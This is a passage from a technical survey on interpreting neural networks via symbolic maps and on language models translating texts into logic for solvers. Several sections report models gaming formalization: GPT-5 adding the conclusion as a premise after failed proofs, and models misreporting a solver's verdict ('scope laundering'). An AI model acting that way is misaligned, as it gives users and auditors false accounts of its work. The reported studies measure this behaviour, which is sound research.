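One reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map. A map that captured how the model handles names should have worked for new ones too. But the maps for untrained models did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set is not enough. The new cases must differ from the training cases in a way that the proposed algorithm should handle.

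Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some complicated map does implement it in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the map to control the network's behaviour. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If we explain a child's success with pairs of shapes and faces by the general algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with simple maps help predict how language models will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

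They also mention that Sutter and colleagues found the complicated maps very hard to learn. This is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the task with pairs, the one in which the network keeps a copy of the first object. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50%, while the complicated maps were nearly perfect for the other two.

Restricting the test to simple maps helps only partly. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as hoped. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map can contribute part of the solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps connect features that have no causal relationship in the network and so imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear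 to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps increase this risk, but pure rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a symbolic model agree under all matching interventions, this does not show where in the network each concept is. To locate the concepts, researchers have to assign a separate block of the network's variables to each one and show that the agreement holds for those blocks.

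To apply these replies to the driving network, developers should use the simplest map that works, fit it on one set of streets, and test it on streets that look different. They should also run the same procedure on a network with random weights. If that network scores just as well, the result is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Replacing activations with a symbolic formula

An interchange intervention replaces activations with ones the network computed for another image. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead replaced activations with the output of a formula built from symbols.

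The formula treats an input as a set of symbols, called fillers, each of which has a position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The representation of the whole input is

E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA then becomes 3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Without the roles, both pairs would add up to 4.

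In the method, called DISCOVER, researchers first specify the fillers and roles for each input. They then train the vectors, W and b so that the formula's output matches the network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of up to six letters, with ten networks trained for each combination of task and one of four designs. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the average accuracy with the formula was 97.3% in the worst combination and above 99% in all others. Other choices of roles often failed, and a formula without positions always did badly. These failures bear on the objection to flexible maps because they show that the formula can't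 fit just any activations, so a good fit is informative.

The next experiment tested whether a newly trained decoder could reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop after it. It covered seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, the decoder was always right when given the formula's output. For more complex sentences, it did better with the formula's output than with the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, accuracy was 96% with the formula's output and 71% with the real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models realise the symbolic structure only approximately, while the formula realises it without noise. But since the decoder was not part of the language models, this experiment does not show that the models themselves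 use the structure.

They therefore tested GPT-OSS on its own tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of changing the grammar of a sentence. In all 25 layers, the formula replaced the model's activations for the parts of the input that varied between examples. The best results came from roles specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". With these roles, accuracy fell at most 2.4 percentage points below the model's normal level, and the largest drop was in arithmetic.

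The formula also makes it possible to edit one symbol at a time. To change a filler or a role, researchers subtract the old pair's contribution and add the new one:

new activations = old activations − W(f_old ⊗ r_old) + W(f_new ⊗ r_new)

For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked in 97.8% of cases. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, so that "polite tourists" became "polite economists", worked in 98.0%. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. These results are much stronger evidence of causal use than a probe could provide, because the model's output changed as the symbols predicted.

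Editing the activations at a word or number's own position in the text was usually enough to change it. Changing a role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the activations of other words. GPT-OSS apparently stores a symbol's identity mainly at that symbol's position but spreads information about structure over the whole input.

To check further for overfitting, the researchers left certain combinations, such as the letter C in third position, out of the data used to fit the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored every combination as an unrelated unit, the formula would do no better than chance at arranging the unfamiliar ones, which with three of them means being right one time in six. When several combinations were new, accuracy was well above chance on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the exception being arithmetic.

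The scores count correct answers, not agreement with the model's own answers. GPT-OSS normally gets only 76% of the syllogisms right, and a formula with a similar score might get different ones wrong. The researchers also supplied the roles themselves, using a separate program to analyse each input. A good fit shows that the formula captures what the model needs for the task, but it may also contain distinctions the model does not make.

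The formula describes what the activations represent, not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues do not suggest that GPT-OSS calculates tensor products, and they leave to future work how the later parts of the network process the symbols. The roles are reversed from the driving pipeline, since here a readable formula supplies the symbols and the network's weights turn them into an answer.

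## Language models that write facts and rules for a solver

In the driving example, people wrote the rule and the network supplied only the concept values. A language model can supply both. It translates a text, such as a contract or an airline's refund policy, into logical facts and rules, a step known as autoformalization. A solver, a program that draws logical conclusions, then derives an answer and a proof. This saves people the work of writing rules, but the proof then depends on rules that perhaps nobody has checked.

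Three systems from 2023 established the approach. Logic-LM translates a problem into formulas for one of several solvers and returns the solver's error messages to the language model, which revises the formulas. LINC translates a problem into first-order logic several times and takes a majority vote over the solver's answers. Faithful Chain-of-Thought has the language model write its reasoning as a program, then runs the program to get the answer. In each case, the derivation faithfully records how the answer follows from the formulas or program, like the rule trace in the driving example, but it doesn't show whether they match the original text.

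### From text to proof

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, give language models a small puzzle as a worked example:

1. The text states that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice. The question is whether the cat is nice.
2. The model picks a name for the object, "cat", and two predicates, which are properties that an object can have: Blue and Nice.
3. It writes the text as two formulas, Blue(cat) and ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x)). The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". The question becomes Nice(cat).
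4. The rule holds for every x, so it holds for the cat: Blue(cat) → Nice(cat). Since Blue(cat) is given, Nice(cat) follows.

The models write the formulas and the proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Other systems use a solver such as Z3, which checks for a contradiction, as in Paul and colleagues' search for abductive explanations. In this example, the two formulas contradict the opposite conclusion, ¬Nice(cat), so the cat must be nice. If the formulas are compatible with both Nice(cat) and ¬Nice(cat), the answer is "uncertain".

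### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

The solver receives only the formulas, so it cannot detect that they differ from the text. A single mistake in the translation can affect the puzzle in several ways:

| Mistake | What the model writes | Is the cat nice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rule | ∀x (Nice(x) → Blue(x)) | Uncertain |
| Two names for one property | Blue(cat), but ∀x (IsBlue(x) → Nice(x)) | Uncertain |
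| Dropped condition | ∀x Nice(x) | Yes |
| Conclusion added as a fact | Nice(cat) | Yes |
| Contradictory facts | Blue(cat) and ¬Blue(cat) | Both yes and no |

Most of these come from Kim and colleagues' classification of errors. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes the problem with names, in which a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated predicates.

A mistake that leads to "uncertain" gives some warning, because the expected proof is missing. When the model drops the condition, the answer is right and the proof is valid, but the proof doesn't use the cat's colour. The same formula would prove that a green dog is nice. As with a reasoning shortcut, the right answer makes the wrong meaning hard to notice. Contradictory facts are worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

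A mistranslated rule can affect every case it covers, whereas a false concept value for one image in the driving pipeline affects one decision. A person could find the mistake by reading the rules, but there may be too many to read. An, Bayless and colleagues report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that their system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables.

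### How often translations change the meaning

A translation that runs without errors can still be wrong. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a solver could run 96% of the translations of FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in fairly natural English, but only 71% of the resulting answers were correct. On two collections with simpler, artificial sentences, both figures were close to 100%. Some of the mismatches come from errors in FOLIO itself, where Kim and colleagues found contradictory premises or a wrong label in eight of the 203 problems they used.

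Real documents are harder. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from confidentiality agreements and asked whether each one entails a given statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They compared three methods: have the model judge the text directly, have it translate the text into formulas and judge those, or have it translate the text and use Z3 to determine the answer.

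| Model | Model judges text | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns of figures show accuracy, and the last shows how often the code for Z3 remained unusable after three rounds of correction. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 48% of the time, and the solver did worse than that with two of the models.

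Part of the difficulty is that contracts leave a lot unstated. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. To conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those in the agreement, one must assume that the agreement names the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer would probably assume this, but a solver must be given it as a formula. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the data by strict logic, they changed 89 labels from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "neutral". Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of cases.

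Language models often fill such gaps without being asked. When translating a clause that required a party to return all materials, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract, neither of which the clause mentioned.

The newest models make far fewer mistakes, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements into Lean. GPT-5.2, as the judge, rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5. A two-stage review confirmed only one error by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5, or 0.5% and 1.4% of each model's translations that compiled. The true rates may be higher, because the review didn't cover translations that the judge had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, including for its own translations.

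An automatic judge becomes less useful as translations improve. Suppose it rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of translations are wrong, it correctly rejects 27% of all translations and wrongly rejects 7%, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, it correctly rejects 0.9% and wrongly rejects 9.9%, so just 8% of its rejections are real errors.

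These results may not carry over to laws and contracts. Lean has a large library of mathematical definitions, but a model that translates a contract usually has to invent its predicates. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into temporal logic, reached 96–100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets, but its main limitation on driving law was missing vocabulary. *NeuroSTAR* also removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so older error rates for this kind of translation may be unreliable.

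### Formulas written to fit an answer

A language model might also settle on an answer first and then write formulas that lead to it. The proof would still be valid, but it would not be the reason for the answer. Kim and colleagues tested this with the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. They told each model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", and allowed it to report failure. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support only one of the two. In another version of the test, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the example of a model reporting failure.

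The models mostly reported failure when they could not find a proof. Each model proved both answers for only 3–5% of the FOLIO problems, and most of those problems were faulty. On the 100 problems from a second dataset, the figure was 3–11%, partly because some questions were ambiguous. The hint had a modest effect. With it, 17 of 49 wrong answers relied on unfaithful formulas, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

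GPT-5 behaved differently when the researchers split the task, so that it first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. In 107 of 909 runs, it added premises of its own. In 59 of the 105 such cases that the researchers analysed, it declared the conclusion to be a fact. It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas after writing them, but it made mistakes when writing them.

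In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. The proof also needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last Summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as a fact. It then answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified the added fact as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. In its written reasoning, it noted that this reading would make the proof trivial. It answered "true", which was correct.

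A program can catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because its formulas never changed, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it too. The experiment found no systematic fitting of formulas to answers, but the method can easily miss wrong formulas that lead to the right answer.

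A model can also ignore its own formulas. When Wang and colleagues asked models to run the solver on their own formulas and report its verdict, the models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" although Z3, given the same formulas, found neither. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% if Qwen's unusable code is excluded). This behavior, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering, helps explain how models could be more accurate than the solver with the same formulas, since they could rely on assumptions that the formulas did not contain. Presenting those formulas as the reason for the verdict would be misleading, even when the verdict is right. Developers can prevent this by taking the verdict directly from the solver.

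### Translating back and comparing

A solver can help check a language model's translation of a rule into logic even when there is no correct translation to compare it with. The model translates the rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) applied this check to 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas were not equivalent, the model identified the faulty step and repaired it, up to three times.

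They also used a small language model to check whether the English back-translation was unrelated to the original rule or contradicted it, which they call drift. These are the combined results for both models and both sets of rules:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both formulas equivalent | 57% | 83% |
| Drift, all rules | 19% | 18% |
| Drift, rules with equivalent formulas | 15% | 15% |
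| Drift, other rules | 24% | 31% |

Passing the test is some evidence of a good translation, since drift was about half as common among the rules that passed after repair. But the repairs greatly increased agreement between the formulas while hardly reducing drift. One likely reason is that more than half of Claude's repairs changed only the second formula, and a user would rely on the first. The drift measure is also noisy, because the small model can misjudge legal language.

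One of the researchers then assessed 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the test. One of the 14 that passed had a minor fault, as did three of the 11 that failed. None of the 25 was badly wrong. A formula that fails the test is therefore worth checking, but it may still be correct.

The test also can't detect an error that is carried through the whole round trip. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop at a red light unless a police officer waves them through. If the first formula omits the exception for the officer, the English version and the second formula will omit it too. The two formulas will then be equivalent, so they will pass the test even though both are wrong.

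### Comparing several translations

Developers can also ask for several translations and choose the most common one, although it isn't always the intended one. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that disagreement between repeated translations exposed hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. This could mean that a request needs valid credentials of any kind, that both computers must present certificates, or that the request must also carry a signed permission for payments. A company that enforces the requirement can safely choose a formula that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. A customer who relies on the requirement should assume no more than it guarantees.

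In one method, a solver orders the candidate formulas from strict to lenient. A language model then moves down the order and judges at each step whether the additional cases the next formula allows still satisfy the requirement. On 20 security requirements from Amazon Web Services (AWS), experts found none of the chosen formulas too lenient, while majority voting chose an unsafe formula for five. When the same language model judged each candidate separately, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula for five requirements and rejected every candidate for another six.

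Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe if the language model never accepts a step that it should reject. This assumption sometimes fails. In a larger test with 152 requirements, they inspected the suspicious choices by hand and found three that were too lenient.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against company rules

AWS sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A company uploads a policy, and language models translate it into rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question about the policy, language models translate the question and answer too, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

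An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee for it. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but the discount then falls to 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers "no".

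Without credits, the price is $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over the budget. With credits, it is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.13. The visitor can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is just within the budget. The solver therefore finds that "no" does not follow from the rules, and the service displays one case in which the visitor can enter and one in which they cannot. Two Claude models that checked the chatbot's answer without a solver wrongly accepted it.

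To reduce translation errors, three language models translate each answer, and a solver compares the results. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, with policy rules that nobody had reviewed:

| Requirement | Wrong answers approved | Valid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 16.9% | 6.8% |
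| All three agree | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of over 99%, meaning that wrong approvals made up less than 1% of all decisions, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. A customer who sees an approval will care more about how often approvals are wrong. The last column shows that about one in 18 was wrong even when all three translations agreed. The strictest setting also failed to approve 85% of valid answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable in regulated industries because a company can have the chatbot revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee.

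In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review improved the rules. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. One problem involved passengers who were denied boarding. The policy exempts them from its general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. The translation had turned both the general rule and the exemption into rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other for these passengers. The review used about two-thirds of the test cases, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

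Even a perfect translation covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve the claim. Likewise, the car in the driving example ignores a fallen branch because its concept list is incomplete.

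### Marking what an audit explanation guarantees

*Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a prospective study of a neuro-symbolic system that helps screen patients for a national prostate cancer trial. The researchers reported that the patients considered eligible were a more diverse group.

In regulated fields such as medicine, inspectors may later ask for the reasons behind a decision. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (June 2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev propose that the explanation mark which parts the system's structure guarantees and which are only a best effort. They work on quality control in drug manufacturing, where a formal process model prescribes the steps and a language model carries out some of them.

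Suppose a factory finds contaminated raw material. The process model requires a severity rating of minor, major or critical, and a critical rating requires the company to notify the authorities. The language model chooses "minor". A marked explanation might look like this:

| Statement | Source | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The rating took place at the prescribed step. | Process model | Guaranteed |
| "Minor" is a permitted rating and requires no notification. | Automatic check of the output | Guaranteed |
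| The contamination is minor because it affected only one container. | Language model's stated reasons | Best effort |

The last statement needs the weaker mark because the rating may be wrong, and the model may have chosen it for reasons other than those stated. If the contamination was in fact critical, both guaranteed statements would still be true, although the company should have notified the authorities.

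Rombach and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not built such a system. They also want language models to help translate regulations into the constraints that the process model enforces. If a language model mistranslates a regulation, the system will reliably enforce the wrong constraint, and the explanation will mark the result as guaranteed. Inspectors would also need to know who wrote each constraint and how it was checked against the regulation.
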